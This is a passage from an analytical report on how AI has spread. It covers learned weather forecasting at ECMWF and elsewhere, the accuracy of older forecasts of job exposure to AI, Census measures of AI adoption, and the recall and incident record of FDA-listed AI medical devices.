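Technology companies then moved to much finer grids. In 2022 Nvidia and its research partners released FourCastNet, whose grid had points a quarter of a degree apart, about 31 times as many as Durran's model. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed within the year. Pangu-Weather, trained on 39 years of reanalysis, beat ECMWF's physical model on every variable its developers tested. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and outperformed ECMWF's best single physical forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

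*Inductive biases in deep learning models for weather prediction* (2023), a review of the field, calls this rise "quick and unexpected". Experts had commonly thought that forecasting several days ahead was too difficult for deep learning and considered "the existing numerical models too strong to compete against". By the time of the review, ECMWF was running several of the companies' models.

ECMWF also built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and put it into operation on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS beat leading physical models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth as much energy per forecast. Andrew Charlton-Perez, in the University of Reading's *ECMWF AI forecasts become operational* (2025), called it the first AI-based model to go into operation at a major weather centre. On 1 July 2025 ECMWF added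 an *ensemble*, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes.

In the year ECMWF had planned to use machine learning to speed up two parts of its physical model, it was also running a complete learned model.

### Operational use in late 2026

ECMWF now runs both learned and physical models. Its learned model, AIFS, produces forecasts four times a day for up to 15 days ahead. On 4 December 2026 the centre announced experimental learned forecasts for up to six weeks ahead. Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS* that these match the skill of the centre's physical ensemble from the second week to the sixth. To test them fairly, the developers kept the years 2007 to 2011 out of the training data. Schultz and colleagues had found that overlap between test and training data inflated the results of several earlier studies.

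The United States has had its own learned ensemble since December 2025. In 2025, the National Hurricane Center also began using Google DeepMind's hurricane model in its official forecasts, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

DeepMind's model now predicts the paths of hurricanes more accurately than official forecasters do. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in the Atlantic and Pacific up to early September, the model's track errors were as much as 30% smaller five days ahead. It predicted storm strength only as well as the official forecasts did. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, who deliberately give up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes that would confuse people planning an evacuation. During Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts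 changed far more from one run to the next.

### The physical models behind the learned ones

The table compares the main stages of forecasting at ECMWF.

| Stage | In 2021 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the current weather | Data assimilation with a physical model | The same, with a learned alternative at the prototype stage |
| Predicting the weather from that estimate | Physical model | Physical and learned models side by side |
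| Producing the record of past weather | Physical model and data assimilation | The same |

Learned models depend on the first and third stages. ECMWF acknowledges that AIFS "still depends on traditional weather forecasting", because it learned from ERA5 and the centre's operational analyses, and starts each forecast from one of those analyses. ECMWF is now producing ERA6, a successor to ERA5 that will cover more than 75 years, and expects the first data at the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

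This dependence makes the total energy saving smaller than the saving on forecasts alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a centre uses 100 units of energy for its physical forecasts and 30 for its analyses. Replacing the physical forecasts with a learned model that needs a thousandth of the energy would reduce the total from 130 to 30.1, a saving of 77%, not counting the energy used for training. If the centre kept the physical forecasts as well, the total would rise to 130.1. ECMWF's supercomputers still run physical models and data assimilation along with a growing number of AI systems, as Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services*.

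As physical weather models improved, they became harder for learned models to beat, just as improving disk drives became harder for electronic memory to beat. But unlike better disk drives, better physical models also helped their competitors, by producing better records for the learned models to train on.

ECMWF is trying to remove the dependence on the physical model. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns from observations alone, with no reanalysis and no analysis from the physical model. The prototype reads the latest 30 hours of measurements in six-hour blocks and can produce a forecast within minutes of receiving new ones. So far it uses only some of the available instruments. It is close to the complete replacement that Schultz and colleagues had in mind, but in November 2026 it was still a prototype.

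Another approach keeps part of the physical simulation. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* presents NeuralGCM, which calculates large-scale air movements from equations and uses learned components for the rest. Its forecasts are about as accurate as those of purely learned models up to ten days ahead.

### Extreme weather and conditions outside the record

Learned models have predicted the tracks of some dangerous storms well. In October 2026 Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle near Destin. The American and European physical ensembles had predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the timing to within a few hours. The European and American learned ensembles also predicted the track much better than their physical counterparts, according to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not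 All AI Models are Created Equal*. The analysis is preliminary and covers a single storm, but the figures for the whole season also favour DeepMind's model.

The strength of a storm can be harder to predict. ECMWF's learned model underestimated the strength of hurricanes so badly that a simple estimate from past storms would have done better. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season. The correction applies to the single forecast but not yet to the ensemble, which professional forecasters find more useful.

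The coarse grid is probably part of the problem. ECMWF's learned ensemble has a resolution of 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physical one, and a hurricane's strongest winds can occupy a ring only a few tens of kilometres across. Another likely cause is that single-forecast models are usually trained to minimise average squared error. Suppose a storm has an even chance of hitting a town with winds of 60 metres a second or missing it and leaving winds of 20. Predicting 40 gives an average squared error of 400, while predicting either real possibility gives 800. The model therefore learns to predict 40, even though the wind will be either 20 or 60. Ensembles reduce this problem because their members can predict different outcomes.

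Learned models may also struggle in conditions that the training record barely covers. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning*, warn that these models have limited ability to extrapolate at the edge of their training range or beyond it. NeuralGCM's developers likewise say that it does not extrapolate to a substantially different climate. A storm that is rare in Florida may resemble many others elsewhere in a global record, so a learned model can still have plenty of examples to learn from. It has no such examples for a heatwave hotter than any in the record, and these heatwaves become more likely as the climate warms.

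Physical models can also fail in new conditions, since engineers tune their parameterisations to past observations, but their basic equations don't depend on how often something has happened before. While a centre runs both kinds of model, forecasters can compare the results and look more closely when they differ. A centre that switched off its physical forecasts to save money would lose that check, which may never have been listed as one of the forecasts' functions. AECL similarly lost an unlisted safeguard when it removed the Therac-25's interlocks.

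### Which doubts were sound

Durran and colleagues came closest to foreseeing the change, since they were openly working to replace the physical model before most of the field took the idea seriously. WeatherBench also raised the possibility, and it provided ERA5 data and an agreed set of scores. Chip designers had rarely known what a sewing machine needed, but these resources let computer scientists work on weather without first becoming meteorologists. WeatherBench thus spread what Bresnahan calls entrepreneurial knowledge, which helps explain how technology companies caught up so quickly.

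ECMWF knew that learned models might completely replace physical simulation, yet its roadmap gave the possibility one line in an appendix. Peter Dueben, the roadmap's first author, had published an early test of neural-network forecasting with a colleague in 2018. ECMWF also had the best data and had helped to create the benchmark. It was right that nobody could credibly put a date on a breakthrough. Its mistake, if it was one, was to set dates only for additions to the existing system, which made them look like the most important changes to come. It adapted quickly and had its own learned model in operation four years after the roadmap.

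Schultz and colleagues were right that existing results were weak, that some were too good to be true, and that physical constraints would help. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that rain forecasts improved substantially when the developers added layers to keep the output within physical limits. But learned models had overtaken physical ones on many measures before that update, so they did not need the constraints to succeed.

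Schultz and colleagues also misjudged which part of forecasting deep learning would replace first. They thought it would suit the complete process, from observations to finished forecast, better than the physical model alone. Developers replaced the model first because reanalysis gave them decades of complete, tidy examples of how the atmosphere changes over time. Raw observations have gaps, delays and faults, which Schultz and colleagues had listed among the difficulties.

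It is harder to judge whether "fundamental breakthroughs" were needed. The successful models mostly adapted existing types of neural network. GraphCast, for example, is a graph neural network, a type that ECMWF had proposed in its roadmap to explore on small problems. In that sense, predicting the weather from an existing analysis needed less new science than specialists thought. Their warning still applies to the complete forecasting process, which no major centre has yet handed over to a learned model.

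Some of the scepticism had weaker grounds. Schultz and colleagues complained that researchers had tested very simple networks, found them inadequate and concluded that no neural network could do the job. Those researchers were judging a technology by its first version, which is one of Rosenberg's sources of uncertainty. ECMWF also observed that some scientists were defensive because they saw machine learning as a threat.

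### Why a measure of human tasks would miss it

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. A list of a meteorologist's tasks would include reading model output, judging which models to trust, and writing and explaining warnings. It would not include solving the equations of the atmosphere, which people had not done by hand for decades. A high score might correctly suggest that AI could draft a weather bulletin, and a low score that people would still issue the warnings, but neither would show that AI was about to replace the simulation both tasks depend on.

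Two weather services with the same staff and duties would get the same score even if one used a physical model and the other a learned one. Their computing budgets and forecast accuracy would differ. A meteorologist opening the usual map in 2026 might not notice which kind of model produced it.

The people who develop physical models are an exception, because the substitution could directly affect their work. But they are a small part of the profession, and they still have analyses and reanalyses to produce. Hurricane forecasters may be affected later. They used to add accuracy by comparing and correcting several models, but now a single model often predicts a storm's track better than they do. A score based on their tasks might eventually reflect this, but only after AI had replaced the simulation code.

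ECMWF's list of 25 projects would have been a better place to look in 2021, because it covered the work done by computers as well as by staff. The list included replacing physical simulation with learned models, but gave no sign that this would matter more than searching computer logs for faults.

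## Which jobs and sectors AI was expected to reach first, and which it reached

The best-known forecasts of which jobs AI will affect rank occupations by exposure scores or similar estimates. Influential rankings from 2013, 2020 and 2023 are now old enough to compare with what firms and workers have done since.

### Seventy labels and nine measurements

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first labeled 70 occupations 1 if computers could do all of the tasks involved, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then took nine measurements of every occupation from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database of what jobs involve. These covered the abilities they thought hardest to automate, which were creativity, social intelligence and handling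 objects in awkward places. They trained a classifier to predict the 70 labels from these measurements, then used it to give all 702 occupations a probability.

Jobs with a probability of automation above 0.7 made up 47% of American employment. Frey and Osborne thought computers could take these over "perhaps over the next decade or two", starting with transport, office work and factory production. They expected progress to slow after that until engineers learned to automate creative and social work. They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, although people often quoted the 47% as if they had.

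To check the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. On average, it ranked a job they had labelled 1 above a job they had labelled 0 about 89% of the time. This showed that their labels followed a consistent pattern, but the test could not show whether the labels were right. Some of the classifier's results also contradicted the labels. For example, they had labelled waiters 0, but the classifier gave waiters a probability of 0.94.

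### Patents and task ratings

Michael Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020) used patents rather than researchers' judgement to measure how exposed occupations were to AI. Webb extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's job descriptions. An occupation scored highly if inventors were patenting AI to do its tasks. By this measure, well-educated workers such as chemical engineers and optometrists were the most exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had expected computers to replace mainly low-paid work.

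Patents also describe machines and their controls, so Webb could in principle have used them to find replacements inside products. But Webb was studying jobs, so he counted only what overlapped with human tasks.

By 2023 attention had moved to large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can write prose and computer code. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) called a task exposed if such a model could at least halve the time a person needed for it, with no loss of quality. Human raters and the model GPT-4 rated tasks by whether a chatbot could do this alone, only with additional software built around the model, or not even with that software. The additional software is a complementary invention, so the ratings partly depended on products that did not yet exist.

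Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot could speed up three of them directly and four more with additional software, while the other three are not exposed. The occupation's exposure score depends on how much the four tasks that need additional software count.

| Weight given to the four software-dependent tasks | Calculation | Exposure score |
|---|---|---:|
| None | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.3 |
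| Half | (3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 | 0.5 |
| Full | (3 + 4) ÷ 10 | 0.7 |

Eloundou and colleagues used the half weight for their main results, which put 19% of American workers in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed. According to the human raters, the share was 3% with the chatbot alone and up to 49% with all the additional software.

AI can also reach occupations with the same score at different times. An occupation with ten tasks scores 0.5 if five are directly exposed or if all ten need additional software. Workers in the first case can start using AI for those tasks as soon as they have a chatbot, while workers in the second have to wait until somebody writes the software and their employer installs it.

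The ratings were less certain than they may appear. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed about direct exposure 80.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each left about 85% of tasks unmarked. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22 for direct exposure, where 1 is a perfect match. It rose to 0.65 when software-dependent tasks were counted as fully exposed.

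Raters also had trouble with tasks for which "there already exists a technology that can reasonably automate the task", such as making reservations. If a booking program already saves the clerk most of the time, the task may look unexposed even when AI is about to replace the program. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only effects on labour, not possible effects on capital, which includes machines and software.

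### Adoption by sector

The main American figures on AI adoption come from a Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function. The table combines figures from the Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) and *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

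| Sector | Autumn 2023, old question | May 2026, new question |
|---|---:|---:|
| All firms | 3.8% | 19.8% |
| Information | 13.8% | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | – | 33.9% |
| Retail | – | About 14% |

The information sector includes software, publishing and telecommunications. In another early Census reading, about 18% of its firms used AI, compared with 1.4% in both construction and agriculture. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census data, put the overall rate at 24.6% by early October 2026. In December, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported a rate above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

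The ranking of sectors by AI use has changed little. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives national results from a longer Census questionnaire used between November 2025 and February 2026. Information, professional services, education and finance were well ahead of agriculture, transport and construction.

Eloundou and colleagues had expected much the same, with high exposure in industries that process information and low exposure in manufacturing, agriculture and mining. Their prediction held at the industry level, though it was fairly safe, since a program that writes text and code is most obviously useful to people who already work at a computer.

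Frey and Osborne considered most health care jobs safe, yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses were using AI by early October 2026, slightly more than the average. This does not contradict their forecast, because a clinic that uses AI for paperwork counts as a user even if no nurse's job is at risk.

### Driving, writing and programming

Frey and Osborne's predictions did much worse for particular kinds of work.

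| Occupation | Probability of computerisation (2013) |
|---|---:|
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 |
| Application software developers | 0.042 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 |

AI reached these occupations in nearly the opposite order. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but people still drive most taxis and trucks. Meanwhile, AI systems write prose and code and create photorealistic images (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that computing tasks, mostly programming, made up 36% of sampled conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

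Frey and Osborne were predicting whether computers could do an entire job, so the fact that people still work as drivers and writers does not show whether they were right about either job. Their forecast also covers the two decades to 2033. But their reasoning about creative work has already failed. They thought the main obstacle was that people could not state what they valued in a poem or a picture clearly enough to put it into a program. Language and image models get around this by learning from examples.

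Frey and Osborne argued that creative work was safe from automation because nobody could write down its rules, even though they had cited a very similar mistake about driving as a warning against underestimating computers. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane thought it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows when turning left across traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had cars that could drive themselves.

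"The Future of Employment" predicted that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable" and that algorithms would learn to write programs from large databases of code. This was one of the paper's best predictions, but its ranking of jobs didn't reflect it. The classifier behind the ranking gave application developers only a 0.042 probability of computerisation, probably because their job requires originality, one of the nine measurements it used.

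The forecast for office work has held up better. Appel and colleagues found that businesses connecting their own software to Claude used it mostly for programming, and used it more for office and administrative tasks than people did in ordinary Claude conversations. Atmospheric scientists had a 0.67 probability of automation, but that figure did not indicate that AI would start to replace their simulation software.

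### Scores based on actual use

Newer exposure scores are based on records of what people do with AI. In *Working with AI* (2025), Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft classified 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot by the work activities involved. They scored each occupation by how much of its work consisted of those activities and how well Copilot handled them.

These scores correlated with the 2023 ratings of direct exposure at 0.73 across individual occupations and 0.91 across broad occupational groups. Errors about individual jobs partly cancel out in a broad group, so the second figure is less useful for judging a single job. Both sets of scores rely on O\*NET, so any mistakes in its job descriptions could inflate both correlations.

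Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory took a similar approach in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). Their measure, "observed exposure", combines the 2023 ratings with records of how people use Claude at work, and gives more weight to automated use. About 97% of the use they observed was in tasks that the ratings classed as exposed. But the ratings classed 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations as exposed, while Claude's use covered only 33%. The ratings were therefore good at identifying tasks that people would not use a language model for, but much less helpful in predicting which of the other tasks people would use one for first.

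For the 2025 Anthropic Economic Index report, Appel and colleagues analysed a million Claude conversations and a sample of the requests that businesses' software sends to Claude automatically. They used an AI model to match this material to O\*NET tasks. The share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task with little further discussion rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. Among the business requests, 77% followed an automated pattern.

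The measured share of automated conversations depends on which model classifies them. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 49% of the August 2025 conversations as automated, while an older model, Sonnet 3.7, classified 45% as automated for the same period.

The index also measures shares of use, not of workers. Suppose two programmers each have 50 conversations a week, and 100 nurses have one each. Half of the conversations are then about programming, although nurses outnumber programmers fifty to one. A student's conversation about a school essay can also match a task that a professional writer does.

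Anthropic's researchers can observe only conversations with Claude and requests to it, so they miss the use of other companies' models and of other AI, such as learned weather models. When a company's software sends Claude a request, the researchers can classify the task, but the published data do not identify the product or what did the job before. The index can therefore show that AI is handling customer enquiries, for example, but not whether it replaced a person, an older program or nothing.

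Jobs and sectors highly exposed to AI have not so far seen large changes in employment. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compared job creation and job losses across American industries up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no relationship with exposure to language models. They note that this could mean either that adoption is slow or that AI does not affect payrolls. Firms' answers to the Census questionnaire of November 2025 to February 2026 also suggest little change. In that questionnaire, 95.7% said that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest were almost evenly divided between increases and decreases (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

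### How the question changes the answer

When the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use in November 2025, the measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to about 18%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that the effect varied by sector. The rate rose by 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. These figures imply that the rate rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Professional firms had been almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI, but with the broader question they were less than three times as likely.

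Little real adoption can have taken place between the two versions of the question. More likely, many manufacturers were using AI in the office but not to make their products. A forecaster who compared sectors across the change in wording would have thought manufacturing was catching up quickly.

Other surveys give much higher rates of AI use. Around the end of 2025, the Census figure was 18%, while 41% of workers in a household survey said they used generative AI at work. In a survey of business executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

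Allen attributes much of the difference to firm size. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but only about 27% of employment, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. A survey that counts every firm equally therefore mostly measures small firms.

But firm size alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts Census data up to October 2026, in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. Weighting these rates by employment gives about 34%, assuming that about 23% of smaller firms used AI. That is less than half of the executives' figure, even though the Census rates are almost a year more recent.

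Very large companies may use AI much more than others in the top size band, which would account for some of the remaining gap. The executives may also have known about uses that the Census respondents were unaware of. Allen notes that 10 to 11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Early surveys of generative AI found that some employees used it without telling their managers, although Allen doubts this still explains much of the difference. Executives may also feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

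A mistaken "no" is harder to detect than a "do not know", which leaves a visible gap in the data. The mistake is most likely when AI is part of something a firm has bought. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that fraud detection was already almost completely automated. A shopkeeper whose bank uses AI to check card payments might honestly report never having used it. New Zealand's factory managers could also have overlooked chips in the machines they bought.

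Response rates are another weakness. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered the longer Census questionnaire, roughly 10% of those the Bureau contacted. If firms that use AI are more willing to answer questions about it, the survey will overstate AI use, and the Bureau cannot correct for this by adjusting for firm size and industry alone.

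Payment records don't depend on what managers remember. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, over twice the Census rate. But the data come from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, and its customers may be unusually quick to adopt new software. Payment records also miss free chatbots and AI included in the price of other products.

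The wording could become a problem again. In September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and Willison reports that the order has affected the Census Bureau. A business owner who uses a chatbot to write emails might hesitate to say the firm uses super intelligence.

### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably take decades to transform the economy. In their account, better models speed up the invention of AI methods, but much of the delay comes from building useful products with those methods and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They cite the decades that factories took to benefit from electric motors. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

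Many people already use AI, but surveys suggest that they use it for only a small share of their working time. In one survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but the researchers estimated that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

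Appel and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. It runs on computers and networks that firms already have, and people can use it by typing or speaking. Factory owners, by contrast, often needed new buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors. By Appel and colleagues' account, AI reached in two years a level of use that the internet took about five years to reach.

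AI may also help remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption. In the past, firms relied on skilled workers to find out how to use a new technology, and the economist Anton Korinek has suggested that AI could now do some of that work. Eloundou and colleagues expected language models to help write the additional software that makes them useful. In the ten-task example, that would move the occupation from 0.3 towards 0.7 sooner. But Appel and colleagues found that complex uses often also depend on giving the model the right information, and some firms may first have to reorganise their data at considerable cost.

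The Census data allow a rough comparison with electric motors. In Fisher and Pry's model, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year.

| Technology and measure | Start | End | Yearly growth in the ratio of users to non-users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Electric motors, share of factory horsepower, 1899–1909 | 4.8% | 24.7% | 21% |
| AI, share of firms, old question, September 2023–September 2025 | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67% |
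| AI, share of firms, new question, November 2025–early October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 65% |

The new question nearly doubled the measured level of AI use but hardly changed the rate of growth. If that rate continues, half of American firms will be using AI by about the end of 2028, and 90% by 2033.

AI is therefore spreading much faster than electric motors did, although the comparison exaggerates the difference. A firm counts as an AI user if it has used AI once in two weeks, even for a trivial job, whereas the figure for motors measures how much of the machinery's power they could supply. The share of a firm's work that AI does would be a more comparable figure, but the Census question doesn't measure it.

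The steady growth also gives little sign yet that AI is speeding up its own adoption. Firms' expectations provide another test, because firms would tend to underestimate adoption if it kept accelerating. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared what firms in the Census survey expected with what they reported six months later. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. According to TechInformed, just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

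The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average error in firms' forecasts of their own AI use at less than 2 percentage points. That is a small error when 20% of firms use AI, but a more significant one for 2023, when fewer than 4% did. The errors also varied greatly between industries. Firms may forecast their own use well because many have already decided what to buy, but those decisions don't help much with predictions ten years ahead.

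Experts asked about the longer term have also expected a long delay between AI becoming able to do work and employers using it for that work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 but that labour would not be fully automated until 2116. These dates are weak evidence, since the forecast for full automation had been 2164 in the previous survey, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023.

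The speed of adoption could matter a great deal to workers. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours of work by 4.6%. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent, because there is time for firms to expand and new products to appear.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for uses that require an organisation to change its procedures, train its staff or satisfy a regulator. It is weaker when AI can replace one part of a system without changing the rest, as learned weather models did. A software supplier can deliver such a replacement to all its customers within days through an ordinary update. The customers don't have to decide to adopt AI, and many may continue to tell the Census Bureau that they don't use it.

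## AI inside medical devices and inside products with no register

A business owner who wonders whether a product contains AI usually has no list to check. Medical devices sold in the United States are an exception, because the FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Researchers have used this list to study what happens after the devices go on sale.

### How a device gets on the list

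The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). The FDA authorised 18 of these entries in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of all entries. Each entry is one authorisation, so a new version of a product can appear separately. Alshahrani estimates that the list covers about 1,195 distinct devices.

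About 96% of the entries reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology in it must not raise different safety questions. Another 2.5% were new kinds of device with no equivalent on sale, and about 1% went through the stricter approval process for high-risk devices.

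One authorisation can support many later ones. In 2018 the FDA created a new product category when it authorised software that alerts doctors to suspected strokes on brain scans, and it has since cleared 85 more products in that category. Alshahrani also cites research that traced many AI devices back, through a chain of comparisons, to devices with no AI. This route suits a firm that replaces conventional image processing with a neural network, because the firm can point out that the job is the same. But a comparison based on the listed job can miss functions that nobody listed, as AECL did with the Therac-25.

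Clearance rarely requires a trial on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to registered prospective trials.

The FDA compiles its list of AI devices mainly by searching the public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that carries the list, states that the list is not comprehensive. A device might be missing if its manufacturer describes its neural network only as "advanced image processing". The list also doesn't record what the AI does or how many hospitals use it.

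About a quarter of the entries are for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners. The AI in these machines typically sharpens the picture, reduces noise or helps position the patient. A radiographer who gets a clearer picture has no particular reason to ask how the scanner made it. Alshahrani suggests that staff may be less aware of this kind of AI than of a separate program, although nobody has studied this directly.

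### Recalls

A recall can mean correcting a device's software while the device stays in hospitals. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 listed devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

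About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Because the 43% is a share of recalls, it shows how early they came but not how common they were. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* nevertheless presents this as a comparison of recall rates.

The age of the devices could explain part of the difference. If every device has been on sale for five years and the risk of recall never changes, a fifth of recalls will fall in the first year. If half have instead been on sale for only one year, the share rises to a third. Many AI devices were new in 2024, so their recalls were bound to be somewhat concentrated in the first year.

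However, Lee and colleagues also estimated the time to first recall, accounting for how long each device had been on sale. They estimated that 3.4% of devices had a first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. The early concentration of recalls therefore seems to be real.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and those from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch products quickly may explain the second result. Hardware could also contribute. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of standalone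 programs. Large public companies make most of the scanners, and recalling a scanner for a loose part counts as recalling an AI device even if the AI worked properly.

Ren and colleagues found weaker evidence that clinical testing matters. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After allowing for other characteristics, devices with no public information about a study had 1.39 times the risk of recall, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference.

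The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the study by Lee and colleagues. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.8% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 were recalled, which it describes as lower than the rate for 510(k) devices without AI. The lower rate could mean that AI devices are safer or that their faults are harder to notice.

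### Reports that rarely identify the fault

Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of them. Babic and colleagues caution that these products are not necessarily worse than others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

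None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Only two reports were classified as deaths, and in both the family member who called the company indicated that the device was not to blame. One injury report concerned software that analyses blood flow to the heart, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst.

Other researchers have tried to count the reports that involve AI faults. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, judged that 108 of 429 reports were potentially related to AI and that another 148 contained too little information to tell, so the share could be anywhere from 25% to 60%. Reuters found 1,401 reports about listed devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The Reuters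 figure is lower partly because it depends on what the person filing the report mentioned, and a nurse may describe a wrong reading without knowing that software produced it.

Even a good algorithm can give a bad result if it receives bad data. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 safety events. Of these, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved problems with the device itself, including its algorithms.

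Reports to the FDA about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, do little to settle whether its AI has harmed patients. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's first three years or so on the market. After its maker added AI in 2021, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured by November 2025. According to Reuters, two patients who had strokes are suing, and the product's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury.

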